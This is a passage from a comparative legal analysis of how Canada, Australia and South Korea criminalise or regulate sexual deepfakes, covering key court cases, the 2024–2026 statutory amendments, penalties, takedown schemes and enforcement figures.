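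She therefore concluded that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when he made the images and when he sent them. This finding answers the objection that a fake exposes no secret, because Duffy treated privacy as including control over one's likeness. But it did not determine the outcome, and a judge with a narrower view of privacy could disagree with it.

### Why the judge acquitted

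Duffy accepted much of the prosecution's case, agreeing that nothing in the section expressly required an image to be real and that Parliament had used broad language in 2014. But several other considerations led her to acquit on 9 March 2026, eleven years after the offence took effect.

One was that Parliament was already changing the law. The government had introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025 to add deepfakes to the definition, and MPs from several parties had described a gap. Duffy asked why Parliament would amend the Code if it already covered AI images. The prosecution admitted that the bill did not help its case, but argued that Parliament can amend a law simply to clarify it.

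The prosecution had further support for that argument in two authorities that Duffy did not discuss. Section 45 of Canada's federal Interpretation Act provides that an amendment is not a declaration that the earlier law was different. In *United States v Dynar* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to let a later change to a money-laundering offence determine the meaning of the old one, because a later Parliament's view of an earlier Parliament's law does not bind the courts. Speeches by MPs in January 2026 are poor evidence of what their predecessors meant in 2014, and Bill C-16 did not exist until almost two years after the defendant sent the last picture.

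The bill mattered more as evidence that the old text was unclear. If the government's own lawyers thought that text did not cover fakes, it is hard to say that it plainly did, and strict construction gives the accused the benefit of that doubt. A judge can use the bill this way without treating it as a guide to what Parliament wanted in 2014. The practical effect on prosecutors is much the same, because a government that explains why a new law is necessary gives the defence an account of the old law's limits to quote.

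Fair notice, which the defence had raised, was another consideration. Duffy observed that other countries had dealt with the problem by naming AI images in their statutes. The doubt about Canadian law was public at the time. Dunn cites an article by the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner from early November 2023, less than three weeks before the first alleged offence, whose title warned that sharing such images "might not be illegal". The defendant's guilty pleas show that he had no basis for thinking his conduct was lawful overall, but a person also needs notice of the particular crime, because crimes differ in penalty and stigma.

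Duffy also thought the change was too large for a court to make. Judges can extend a statute gradually as technology develops, but she called the arrival of generative AI "monumental" and did not want to "force-feed it into incompatible legislation". She also worried about where to draw the line. The lawyers had discussed whether retouching a fingernail would turn a genuine photograph into a fake, and she thought Parliament should answer such questions.

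This is the least convincing of her reasons. The legal question was whether a picture of a person's real face on a different body can be a recording of that person, and it would be the same if the picture had been made with scissors and glue. Puddington had answered it without needing to discuss how important AI is. The fingernail problem is also easy to solve without AI in the definition, since a court could ask whether the picture still shows the person's actual body. Duffy's result is defensible mainly because of the words "visual recording of a person", which she discussed less than the size of the technological change.

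Both decisions came from trial courts and do not bind other judges, but together they gave the government a strong argument for its bill. Justice Minister Sean Fraser told MPs on the justice committee that courts rarely point out the need for new legislation so clearly, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

### How large the gap was

The Halifax defendant was still punished after the acquittal. Criminal harassment carried a maximum of ten years, twice the maximum for the intimate-image offence, and the charge suited his conduct because he had sent several of the pictures to the women themselves. The obscenity conviction is more surprising, because in 2013 the working group had assumed that the offence would apply only to pictures combining sex with violence. He pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide whether a fake nude was enough for the offence.

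The Ontario husband's case better shows what the law missed. Harassment then required the victim to actually fear for her own safety or that of someone she knew. A woman who does not know that her husband is sending fake nudes of her to a stranger has no such fear, and when she finds out, she is more likely to feel humiliated or betrayed than afraid. A man who shared fakes in a group chat without telling the woman in them would have been just as hard to prosecute.

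Victims in some provinces could sue instead. When Dunn wrote in 2024, British Columbia, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island and Saskatchewan had civil statutes that covered altered images, and Manitoba was considering a bill on convincing fakes. Nova Scotia's statute had a definition similar to the one in the Code, and Ontario had no such statute. Both acquittals therefore happened in provinces where the most obvious civil remedy was missing or doubtful, although victims might still have sued for defamation or breach of privacy.

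### The 2026 definition

The government's first draft of Bill C-16 covered fakes that showed a person nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. In January 2026 Dunn warned that this would miss most of the pictures that the chatbot Grok was then producing, such as women in see-through bikinis (CFJC Today's *Federal bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes wouldn't cover X images* (2026)). MPs on the justice committee responded by adding the words "nearly nude", on a motion from the Conservative Andrew Lawton with support from the governing Liberals. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the phrase was too vague. The committee rejected a broader proposal from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party, which would also have included sexualised or humiliating images of women in transparent swimsuits or covered in blood or bruises, according to Narcity's *MPs amend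 bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes*.

The bill received royal assent on 18 June 2026 as the *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), and most of it took effect a month later. It adds "nearly nude" to the old definition, which still covers genuine recordings, and creates a separate category for "a visual representation that is made by any electronic or mechanical means", including "artificial intelligence software". The image must show "an identifiable person who is depicted as nude, as nearly nude", as exposing sexual organs or as engaged in explicit sexual activity. The depiction must also be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person".

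| | Images of children (section 163.1) | Images of adults, 2015 definition | Fakes, added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central words | "visual representation" | "visual recording of a person" | "visual representation" of an identifiable person |
| Real person needed? | No | Yes, and in *NK* the body had to be hers | Yes, but the body can be invented |
| Expectation of privacy needed? | No | Yes, at two points in time | No |
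| Crime to make without sharing? | Yes, with the exception from *Sharpe* | No | No |

Parliament solved the problem in *NK* and *MSK* by using the word "representation", as the child provision does. It also dropped the privacy requirement for fakes, so prosecutors no longer need Duffy's reasoning on that point. The reference to AI, another of Lawton's amendments, probably changes nothing, because "any electronic or mechanical means" already includes software. That phrase also covers an editor who pastes a head onto a body without AI, as in *NK*. A painting done entirely by hand seems to fall outside it, however realistic. The fingernail question is no longer difficult, because a retouched genuine nude is either still a recording or, if it looks real, a prohibited representation.

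The words "nearly nude" have a wider effect on fakes than on genuine photographs. A photograph of a woman in a bikini on a crowded beach would usually fail the privacy conditions. Those conditions do not apply to a generated picture of her in the same bikini, so much depends on how judges interpret "nearly". Justice Department lawyers told senators that the phrase reflected existing appeal decisions. The section also keeps a defence for conduct that serves the public good, which could help a journalist or a teacher.

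### "Likely to be mistaken"

On 16 June, two days before royal assent, Senator Paula Simons proposed deleting the requirement that viewers be likely to mistake the fake for a real recording. The committee's *Evidence* (2026) records the debate. Simons relied on the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a legal charity, which had argued that a realistic image could escape the law because of a single impossible detail, such as a unicorn horn on the woman's head. LEAF argued that the maker wrongs a woman by sexualising her likeness without consent, whether or not anybody is fooled. The Canadian Bar Association had also warned that the definition would leave out unrealistic images that still caused distress.

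Nathalie Levman, a Justice Department lawyer, replied that courts would ask whether the depiction of the person looked real to a reasonable observer, even if the picture placed her in outer space. She said the government intended the definition to cover nude images that software creates from a photograph by estimating what the body looks like. Without the requirement, she said, the offence might extend to satirical cartoons, which the Charter of Rights protects as free expression. The committee defeated the motion. Simons had acknowledged that there was little time for amendments, so the vote does not prove that senators were satisfied with the test.

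Levman's explanation deals with the outer-space example better than with the unicorn horn, which is on the person and not behind her. It also leaves unclear whether the offence covers a realistic fake with "AI-generated" written across the bottom, since nobody who reads the caption is likely to mistake the image for a recording. Dunn pointed out in 2024 that people often label realistic fakes and that the labelled versions can still do harm. The prosecution's best answer is that the statutory test is whether "the depiction" is likely to deceive, which suggests that a court should look at the picture of the woman and ignore the caption. Otherwise a man could avoid the offence by adding a label, and anyone who forwarded the image could crop the label out.

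### Penalties and omissions

The maximum sentence for sharing an intimate image is now ten years instead of five, for both genuine and fake images. It rises to fourteen years if the image was made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault on the person shown, and the person sharing it knew or ought to have known this. A new offence of threatening to share an intimate image also carries up to ten years, and *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16* (2026), a table from the Department of Justice Canada, confirms that it includes threats to share deepfakes. This matters in blackmail cases, although the text is unclear on whether the fake must already exist.

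The Act may also help prosecutors in cases involving teenagers. Dunn mentions schools in Winnipeg and London, Ontario, where boys used nudification apps on pictures of girls in their classes. The working group reported in 2013 that police and prosecutors were sometimes reluctant to use the child pornography provisions for images shared among young people, because of the stigma for both offender and victim. Before 2026 the obvious alternative, section 162.1, did not appear to cover fakes. Its text sets no age limit, though Duffy described it as applying only to adults, so prosecutors should now be able to choose between it and the child pornography provisions.

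The changes do not apply to earlier conduct, so anyone who shared a fake before the amendment can still rely on the reasoning in *NK* and *MSK*. Parliament did not declare that the new paragraph merely clarified the old definition, although it used the clarifying phrase "for greater certainty" in the same Act's clause about non-disclosure agreements. The Department of Justice Canada's backgrounder on the *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) states that the previous offence did not apply to sexual deepfakes.

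Generating a nude of a colleague and showing it to nobody is still not an offence under section 162.1, though it has been an offence in England since February 2026. Witnesses had asked the justice committee to criminalise creation as well as distribution, according to Unpublished's *Justice minister open to expanding definition of sexual deepfakes* (2026). Some MPs seem to have thought that the bill did so, and one told the House of Commons in January that it proposed "criminalizing the creation of deepfakes". But Parliament did not change the acts listed in section 162.1, which all involve sharing, offering or advertising an image. If the person in the picture is under 18, making it is an offence under section 163.1.

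The Act also creates no offence like the English crime of supplying a nudification tool, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge the company behind the Halifax defendant's software would have to rely on the general rules on complicity.

It is also unclear whether the criminal law will get images taken down faster. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who had co-chaired the government's advisory group on online harms, told CP24 that many victims want the picture removed quickly, not a prosecution, and she thought a regulator could do that best. In May the justice committee voted for a 48-hour removal deadline, although a departmental expert could not tell MPs whether it would speed up removals or slow them down. The Justice Department's backgrounder on the final Act does not mention the deadline, and Bill C-63, which would have created a regulator, died in 2025.

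## Australia: a civil penalty under a broad definition

Before generative AI became common, Australia had the kind of regulator that Emily Laidlaw wanted for Canada. Under a scheme dating from 2018, a person who posts an intimate image without consent risks a civil penalty, a sum that a court orders them to pay to the state without convicting them of a crime. The scheme is now part of the Online Safety Act 2021. Its definition of an intimate image already covered deepfakes, but federal prosecutors doubted that the criminal law did, and Parliament replaced the main criminal offence in 2024.

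### How the Online Safety Act works

Section 75 forbids a person from posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone else online without consent. It applies if either person ordinarily lives in Australia. The maximum penalty for each breach was 165,000 Australian dollars in April 2025, and it rises over time.

The definition covers an image that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person undressed, engaged in a private sexual act or showing the genital area. Griffiths (2024), in *Preliminary Bills Digest*, a briefing for members of the federal Parliament, also quotes a provision that it is "immaterial whether material has been altered". The words "appears to depict" matter more for AI, because generating a picture from scratch doesn't alter existing material. The circumstances must also be ones in which an ordinary person would expect privacy. A fake has no real circumstances,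 so this condition makes sense only if it refers to the scene in the picture.

The person pictured, or somebody acting with their authority, must first complain to the eSafety Commissioner, who heads the national online safety regulator, eSafety. If the Commissioner is satisfied that there was no consent, she can send a removal notice to whoever posted the image, to the platform or to the company hosting it. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply. She can also give the person who posted it a "remedial direction", for instance to delete their copies. If they do not comply, she can issue a fixed fine or ask the Federal Court for a penalty, which requires her to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities.

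The Act does not cover making an image, only posting it or threatening to.

### Anthony Rotondo

*eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025) was the first case to result in a civil penalty under the Act. Anthony Rotondo used an online tool to make sexual deepfakes of six Australian public figures. Between November 2022 and May 2023 he posted twelve of the deepfakes on a website devoted to such material.

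On 5 May 2023, when six deepfakes were online, eSafety emailed him a removal notice for two of them and a remedial direction about the two people they showed. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia. "The removal notice means nothing to me," he wrote, adding that eSafety should get an arrest warrant if it thought it was right. He posted six more that month, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. He also ignored two fixed fines of about $3,300 each.

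Rotondo seems to have lived in the Philippines, and eSafety made little progress until he flew to Queensland on holiday in October 2023. It then sued, and a judge ordered him to remove the images, post no more and keep the court papers confidential, since they named the people pictured. He answered with an email copied to 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to news organisations. According to *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023), he attached the confidential papers and deepfakes of other people. Police arrested him the next day on unrelated state charges. He gave eSafety his login details from custody, and its investigators took the images down in November. In December the court fined him $25,000 for contempt.

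### How the court reached $343,500

Rotondo admitted the breaches, so the main question left for Justice Longbottom in September 2025 was the amount.

| Conduct | Maximum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Five posts in November and December 2022 | $111,000 each | $15,000 each |
| One post in March 2023 | $137,500 | $18,500 |
| Six posts in May 2023, after the notice | $137,500 each | $35,000 each |
| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | $26.3 million | $20,000 |
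| Ignoring the remedial direction for 175 days | $26.3 million | $20,000 |
| Total | $54.2 million | $343,500 |

The maximum penalty for ignoring the notice is so high because each day counts as a separate breach. The judge treated the 175 days as one course of conduct, but not the twelve posts, because Rotondo had made the last six in deliberate defiance of the Act. The Commissioner had asked for between $400,000 and $450,000, arguing that the first case under the Act called for particular deterrence. The judge rejected the argument that being the first case justified a higher penalty, and gave Rotondo credit for helping with the removal. Rotondo said he had no money but offered no evidence of this. The judge nevertheless accepted that he was not well-resourced.

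Rotondo also argued that the images were not defamatory and that he had posted them on a pornography site, not on social media. Neither point mattered under section 75, nor did it matter that viewers of that site would expect fakes. One of the people pictured wrote in her complaint, "Even though it is clearly a fake video, I feel violated."

The case is a weak precedent on the definition. Two Canadian judges had to decide whether a "visual recording of a person" could include a fake, and held that it could not, but the Australian wording plainly covered fakes. The Australian judge checked that the agreed facts met the definition, but Rotondo had no lawyer and did not dispute the point. Another defendant could still argue that nobody expects privacy in a scene that never happened, an argument that worried federal prosecutors about the criminal law.

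### The offence that prosecutors doubted

Before September 2024 the relevant crime was using a carriage service, such as the internet, in a way that reasonable people would find menacing, harassing or offensive. An aggravated version, added in 2018, carried up to six years in prison if the offender had transmitted "private sexual material". That term included depictions of people who only appeared to be engaged in sexual activity, but the circumstances had to create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

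The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, the federal prosecution service, thought this left out many deepfakes. Its submission, quoted in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Key Issues* (2024), gave the example of a man who puts a woman's face on a publicly available pornographic video. Neither her face nor the video was private, so the result would generally not be private sexual material. The offence would apply if he instead edited other acts into a sexual picture she had shared in confidence. On this reading, the law gave least protection to a woman who had never taken such a picture. The government used this argument to justify a new offence.

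The opposition supported the bill's aim but said existing law already covered deepfakes. Its parties had been in government in 2018, and the explanatory memorandum to their legislation had used almost the same example as the prosecutors, a face from an innocuous picture placed on another body. Scarr (2024), in *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*, asked what purpose the words "appears to be engaged in" served if they did not cover this case, and noted that the prosecutors had cited no court decision. Fletcher (2024), in *Second Reading Speech*, asked why the government had not added a short clause saying that people can generally expect privacy in any sexual material that uses their likeness. According to Information Age's *Deepfakes crackdown passed into law*, Senator Michaelia Cash saw "no clear rationale" for the bill.

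They were probably right about what Parliament had meant in 2018. Australian courts can use an explanatory memorandum to confirm their reading of a statute, and this one was unusually direct. But the privacy condition was still in the text, and strict construction would have given a defendant the benefit of any real doubt about it. An offence is also of little use to victims if the prosecution service believes it does not apply, even if the service is wrong. These problems justified changing the law, though Fletcher's short clause might have been enough.

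### What the 2024 Act changed

The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, in force since 3 September 2024, makes it a crime to use a carriage service to transmit material that "depicts, or appears to depict" an adult in a sexual pose or activity, or shows their sexual organs, anal region or, for a woman, breasts. The offender must know that the person does not consent, or be reckless about whether they do, which includes giving it no thought. The prosecution no longer has to prove an expectation of privacy, or that the conduct was menacing, harassing or offensive. The maximum penalty is still six years in prison.

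The section treats genuine material the same as anything that technology has "created, or altered in any way". Only an explanatory note beneath it mentions artificial intelligence and deepfakes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* calls this drafting technology-neutral, which is fair because the operative words don't name any technique. The note makes clear that AI is covered without limiting the offence to it.

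The drawback of this offence is its breadth. It covers genuine pictures as well as fakes, and a Senate committee that examines how bills affect people's rights asked whether it might cover non-sexual nudity. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction* (2024) reports that the scrutiny committee also asked whether the government had considered keeping the old offence and adding one for deepfakes alone. Fletcher objected that the new offence would extend to obvious fakes such as cartoons. In its explanatory memorandum, the government says that "appears to depict" means a likeness close enough for somebody to mistake it for the person, but the Act itself does not say this. Much therefore depends on an exception for material that a reasonable person would consider it acceptable to transmit, which the government expects to protect satire. Defendants have to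 point to some evidence that the exception applies, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Fletcher said, incorrectly, that defendants would have to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

In May 2024 the government announced a ban on creating deepfake pornography as well as sharing it. The Act does not go that far, because the Constitution gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications but no general power over technology. Someone who made and transmitted the material faces seven years instead of six, but making it without sharing it is not a federal crime. Senator Larissa Waters complained that the Act did nothing to stop people creating the images. The Act also does not cover threats, although prosecutors can charge some of these under the older menacing and harassing offence.

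The maximum is also seven years for someone who commits the offence after receiving three or more civil penalty orders, mainly for posting intimate images. Rotondo may already have passed this threshold, which seems meant for persistent offenders, after receiving twelve penalties for posting in a single judgment. The government promised to review the threshold after two years, a period that ended in September 2026.

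The 2024 Act does not apply to pictures of people who appear to be under 18, because the offences on child abuse material already cover them. Those offences extend to a "representation of a person" who appears to be a child. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales court upheld a conviction for possessing a cartoon, holding that "person" includes imaginary people. A man in Situation A, who generates a realistic image of an invented child and keeps it at home, therefore probably commits an offence there punishable by up to ten years in prison. In March 2025, federal police announced charges against two Australian men over AI-generated material, as part of an operation in 19 countries.

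### Victoria and New South Wales

Making a deepfake of an adult is a matter for the states. Victoria dealt with it in 2022, two years before the federal Act. Victoria's definition of an image includes one "digitally created" by generating it or by altering or manipulating another image. Producing an intimate image without consent, distributing it and threatening to distribute it are separate offences, each with a maximum sentence of three years. The conduct must also be contrary to community standards. The offences do not require the use of a carriage service, so they cover showing a friend a fake on a phone.

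New South Wales had legislated in 2017, but its offence of making an image without consent depended on the word "record", defined as "record, take or capture". Gotsis explains that software that produces a deepfake does none of these things. The separate offences of distributing an image and threatening to do so covered a picture that someone had "altered to appear to show" private parts. Those words could cover a nudified photograph, but it was doubtful that they covered a picture generated from scratch, and a trial might have become an argument about how the software worked. The two states' laws differed largely because Victoria's used "generating" as well as "altering".

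In April 2025 Gotsis recommended amendments along Victorian and federal lines, and pointed out that neither state's intimate-image offences covered fake sexual audio.

### Takedown or prosecution

In 2023–24, the latest year for which Gotsis's paper gives figures, the regulator received 7,270 reports of intimate images shared without consent and had a 98% success rate in removing reported material, from 947 locations on 191 platforms. The rate is impressive, but it is unclear how it relates to the 7,270 reports when the removals came from only 947 locations. The figures do not separate fakes from genuine pictures or include removal times. Still, no criminal court could process thousands of complaints a year, and victims who use the scheme do not have to wait for a verdict. Fletcher, whose government created the scheme, said that victims overwhelmingly wanted the material taken down as quickly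 as possible.

Rotondo's case shows where this approach fails. The first two images stayed online for almost a year, and the penalty came more than two years after the notice. The court accepted that the material would probably never have come down without his cooperation, which he gave only after his arrest. A removal notice works quickly when the platform wants to obey the law, but it does little against a hostile site and a man living abroad. A large penalty may not deter someone who cannot pay it. The Australian Federal Police Association made this last point to the Senate inquiry, describing such offenders as "effectively impervious to civil proceedings".

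Prison is a threat even to people with no assets, but like a civil penalty, it can't be enforced while they are out of reach. There is little evidence on how far the new offence deters anyone. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor who gave expert evidence in Rotondo's case, thought that people may be deterred if they know the conduct is unlawful and that punishment is likely. In New South Wales, the number of proven charges under the intimate-image offences rose from 178 in 2018 to 461 in 2024, and about 65% of the charges since 2017 involved domestic violence. Police and courts are using such laws, but the increase could reflect more reporting or more offending, and the figures don't measure how many people the law deterred.

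Criminal law is also a harsh way to deal with teenagers. Australia's National Children's Commissioner, Anne Hollonds, warned that the federal offence could send children as young as ten to prison, and the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, acknowledged that children could face charges. Prosecutors would have to prove that a child aged ten to thirteen knew the conduct was wrong. For a fifteen-year-old who has made a fake of a teacher, a removal notice and a remedial direction may be enough. Julie Inman Grant, then the eSafety Commissioner, supported the new offence for the more serious cases and said her own scheme was meant to repair harm rather than punish. A conviction also rules out a later civil penalty for substantially the same conduct.

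## South Korea: a deepfake offence of 2020 and its amendment in 2024

Australia could use its civil penalty scheme against deepfakes because the definition of an intimate image was broad. South Korea instead created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes in 2020, more than three years before England began to punish people for sharing them. Korean courts have therefore largely avoided the question that troubled the Canadian judges, whether a fake nude counts as a recording. But the new offence had gaps, and after a scandal in 2024 the National Assembly rewrote it and made it a crime even to watch a sexual deepfake.

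### The offence of 2020

Korea already punished secret filming under Article 14 of the Act on Special Cases concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, which sets a maximum of seven years in prison for sexual filming of a person's body against their will. In *2024Do10477* (2024), the Supreme Court of Korea repeated its long-standing view that the article covers only direct filming of the body, not filming a picture of it. Someone who turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image does not film anyone's body. Sharing the result may break a separate ban on distributing obscene images online, but that carries at most a year in prison.

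The National Assembly added article 14-2 in March 2020. Under the text in the Ministry of Government Legislation's *성폭력범죄의 처벌 등에 관한 특례법* (2022), a person who made a fake committed the offence if all of these conditions applied:

- he edited, synthesised or processed a photograph, video or sound recording of someone's face, body or voice;
- the result could arouse sexual desire or cause shame;
- he acted against that person's will;
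- he did it for the purpose of distribution, which included selling the result, providing it to someone or showing it publicly.

The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $38,000. Distributing the result carried the same penalty, even if the person shown had agreed to the editing but not to the distribution. Distributing it online for profit carried up to seven years in prison.

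The article covers voices, unlike the intimate-image offences in Victoria and New South Wales. It does not mention artificial intelligence, although lawmakers wrote it in response to deepfakes. That omission has helped prosecutors, because many of the fakes that reach court are crude. Han Min-kyung, a Korean researcher, examined 124 first-instance judgments and found that clumsy edits were more common than sophisticated ones. Baek and Park (2025) summarise Han's study in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for a women's and family foundation in Gyeonggi Province.

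The article is narrower in covering only offenders who work on an existing recording. Baek and Park warn that it misses a likeness that software generates without an original. They also say it misses a post that places a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details beside a stranger's sex video, so that viewers take the stranger for her. Judges are unlikely to fill these gaps. In *2025Do7058* (2025), which included a charge under article 14-2, the Supreme Court repeated that judges may not stretch a criminal statute or extend it by analogy against the accused.

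### Proving a purpose of distribution

Under the 2020 text, a man who made fakes of a classmate only for himself committed no offence. If police found the pictures on his phone, prosecutors had to prove that he had meant to distribute them. Han found that judges applied this requirement strictly and that it often decided whether they convicted. English lawmakers faced a similar choice in 2025 and left motive out of their offence of making a fake.

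The law also did not punish people for watching the fakes, although possessing or viewing genuine secret footage had been a crime since May 2020. In Asia Economy's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (2022), a police official suggested that lawmakers had not discussed deepfakes thoroughly enough.

Even people whom the offence did cover had fairly little to fear. According to Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, police suspended 38.2% of investigations under article 14-2 in 2023, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes in general. The reason in nearly all the suspended cases was that police had failed to identify or locate the suspect. Of the 129 defendants in Han's study, 48.8% received suspended sentences and 22% went to prison. Jo Hye-min's later study of 152 judgments found a higher share of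 prison terms, 42.8%, but suspended sentences were still more common.

### The Telegram cases

Early in 2024 it emerged that men had made and shared sexual composites of women from Seoul National University over Telegram, a messaging app. In August a similar case came to light at Inha University, followed by reports of school students doing the same to classmates and teachers. By 6 September the Education Ministry had counted 617 victims in schools, including 588 students and 27 teachers.

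Police began a crackdown on 28 August 2024. Within a month they had received 367 reports, which brought the total since January to 812. They had caught 387 suspects by then that year. Teenagers made up 83.7% of those suspects, according to Xataka On's *Deepfake Porn in South Korea Is a Real Issue* (2024). Korean police statistics normally count 19-year-olds as teenagers, so the share who were legally minors may be slightly lower. Reports for the whole year reached 964, up from 180 in 2023.

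### The 2024 amendment

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September 2024, about five weeks after the August cases began to emerge. BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content* reported doubts that the rush of bills would produce effective law. The changes took effect on 16 October, the day the government promulgated them.

| Conduct | Fakes, 2020 text | Fakes, since October 2024 | Genuine secret footage |
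|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years, if for distribution | Up to 7 years, whatever the purpose | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |

Lawmakers mostly copied the penalties for secret filming, so Korean law now punishes a convincing fake about as severely as a real recording. Courts can still impose a fine for every offence except distribution for profit.

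Because the possession offence began without a grace period, anyone who still had old deepfakes could become an offender the day it took effect. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *2026Do541* (2026). Between May 2019 and December 2020 the defendant had saved 195 fakes, including one he had made from a photograph of a woman in his university class. Police seized them in December 2024. The Gwangju High Court acquitted him of possession because he had done nothing new to keep control of the files after the law changed. The Supreme Court overturned that part of the judgment. It held that possession is a continuing crime, so prosecutors could charge him for the two months after 16 October 2024, though not for the years before.

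This is a reasonable answer to the objection about fair notice, since he could have avoided the offence by deleting the files. It works less well for someone who had forgotten the files existed, although such a person could argue that he no longer knowingly possessed them.

### Punishing people who only watch

South Korea's offence covers viewing, unlike the English, Canadian and Australian intimate-image offences. One objection is that people may not know what they are looking at. Police said in 2022 that most viewers of deepfakes claimed they could not tell the videos were fake. The Assembly's judiciary committee tried to protect such people by limiting the offence to those who "knowingly" possessed or viewed the material, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024). The word "knowingly" does not appear in the Supreme Court's 2026 account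 of the enacted article, but the Court held that possession is a crime only when the holder knows what the file is, which gives much the same protection. A viewer who honestly took a deepfake for a film of a consenting actress should therefore have a defence. One who took it for genuine secret footage would have a poor excuse, because watching that is also a crime.

Jeong Kyung-hwan, whose work Baek and Park summarise, objects that the amended law is too vague and may restrict free expression. He wants it to define the banned material more precisely, including how much alteration is necessary and whether viewers must be able to identify the victim. The vagueness is harder on viewers than on makers, because a man who makes a fake usually knows whether he asked the woman, while a stranger who sees it online has to guess. Viewers have to guess less in a Telegram room where members trade pictures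 of classmates, which was the situation lawmakers had in mind.

Supporters of the offence can reply that the audience is part of the harm. Baek and Park describe victims of leaked sexual footage who kept hearing from acquaintances who had seen it, and one woman left her job after the gossip reached her employer. Demand also matters, since more than a fifth of the offenders in Jo's study had asked someone online to make the picture. These arguments justify punishing people who join such rooms or order pictures better than they justify up to three years in prison for watching one video once. The offence is also difficult to prove against someone who saves nothing. In November 2024 the Assembly gave police one way to prove it by allowing undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against adults, according to Asia Economy's *Undercover Investigations for Digital Sexual Crimes Against Adults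 Allowed*. Police could previously conduct such investigations only when the victims were minors.

### Real children, invented children and invented adults

Korea's child-protection statute sets much heavier penalties. Making child sexual exploitation material carries five years to life in prison, and possessing or viewing it carries at least one year. The definition covers sexual acts by real children and by "persons or representations" that viewers can clearly recognise as children, and a representation need not correspond to any real child. A man in Situation A, who generates a realistic sexual image of an invented child and keeps it at home, therefore probably faces at least five years for making it.

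In *2024Do17801* (2025), the Supreme Court explained how the definition applies to altered images. The defendant had put a real child's face on an unknown woman's naked body and re-photographed another picture of the child in a sexual arrangement. The Court held that a real child does not "appear" in a composite or deepfake, because its creator devised the image. Such a picture can still count as a representation of a child if it shows a sexual act. To decide whether viewers would clearly recognise a child, judges must consider the figure's appearance and physical development, the real person's age and identity, how the picture was made and the setting it shows.

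The Court nevertheless agreed that neither picture met the definition and upheld the acquittal on the child charge, though it said little about why the second picture fell short. The man's conviction for the deepfake offence under article 14-2 stood. The difference in penalty was large, because the child offence carries a minimum of five years, which was then the maximum under article 14-2. Under the ruling, the offence that applies in Situation B, in which someone turns an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image, depends on exactly what the picture shows. A nude composite without a sexual act may fall under the lighter law even though the victim is a real child.

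Invented adults fall outside both statutes. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (The Korea Times, August 2026) reported that a court in Goyang had acquitted a man over AI-generated nude images. A bill from ten members of the ruling Democratic Party would punish people for making, distributing, possessing or viewing sexually explicit AI content about fictional people. Korea already bans the distribution of obscene material, so the bill would mainly extend the law to private conduct. That extension is harder to defend than the 2024 amendment, because no identifiable person suffers when someone views an image of a fictional woman.

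### What the figures show about deterrence

The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) provides the longest series of figures, on deepfake sex videos that reached the state communications regulator for review. The police reports up to 2024 are from Baek and Park.

| Year | Videos sent to the regulator | Reports to police |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 156 |
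| 2022 | 3,574 | 160 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 180 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 964 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 | |

The count fell by nearly a third in 2025, the first full year of the tougher law, which is consistent with the law deterring people. But public attention had also faded by then, the first police crackdown ended in March, and the government reorganised the regulator that autumn. The 2026 count is on course to pass the 2024 peak, but that would not prove that the amendment failed, because AI tools improved over the same period and the count depends on how many videos people find and report.

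Police figures are a worse guide to how common the crime is. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of cases under article 14-2 fell from 229 to 144, while the regulator's count nearly quadrupled. Police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown, 35.2% of all the cybersex crimes they detected, according to Jung's *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). In another crackdown, which lasted six months from 17 November 2025, they caught 1,506 people for online sexual offences of every kind and detained 87, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거* (2026). These totals largely reflect how hard the police are looking, and they do not show how many suspects the courts convicted. The sentencing studies contain little about conduct since the amendment.

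Individual cases show that the threat of prison does not stop everyone. In September 2026 police arrested an officer at a Seoul station, accusing him of spending more than two years making over 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew (Jung Da-hyun, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, 2026). If the accusation is true, he continued after the amendment, which he probably knew about.

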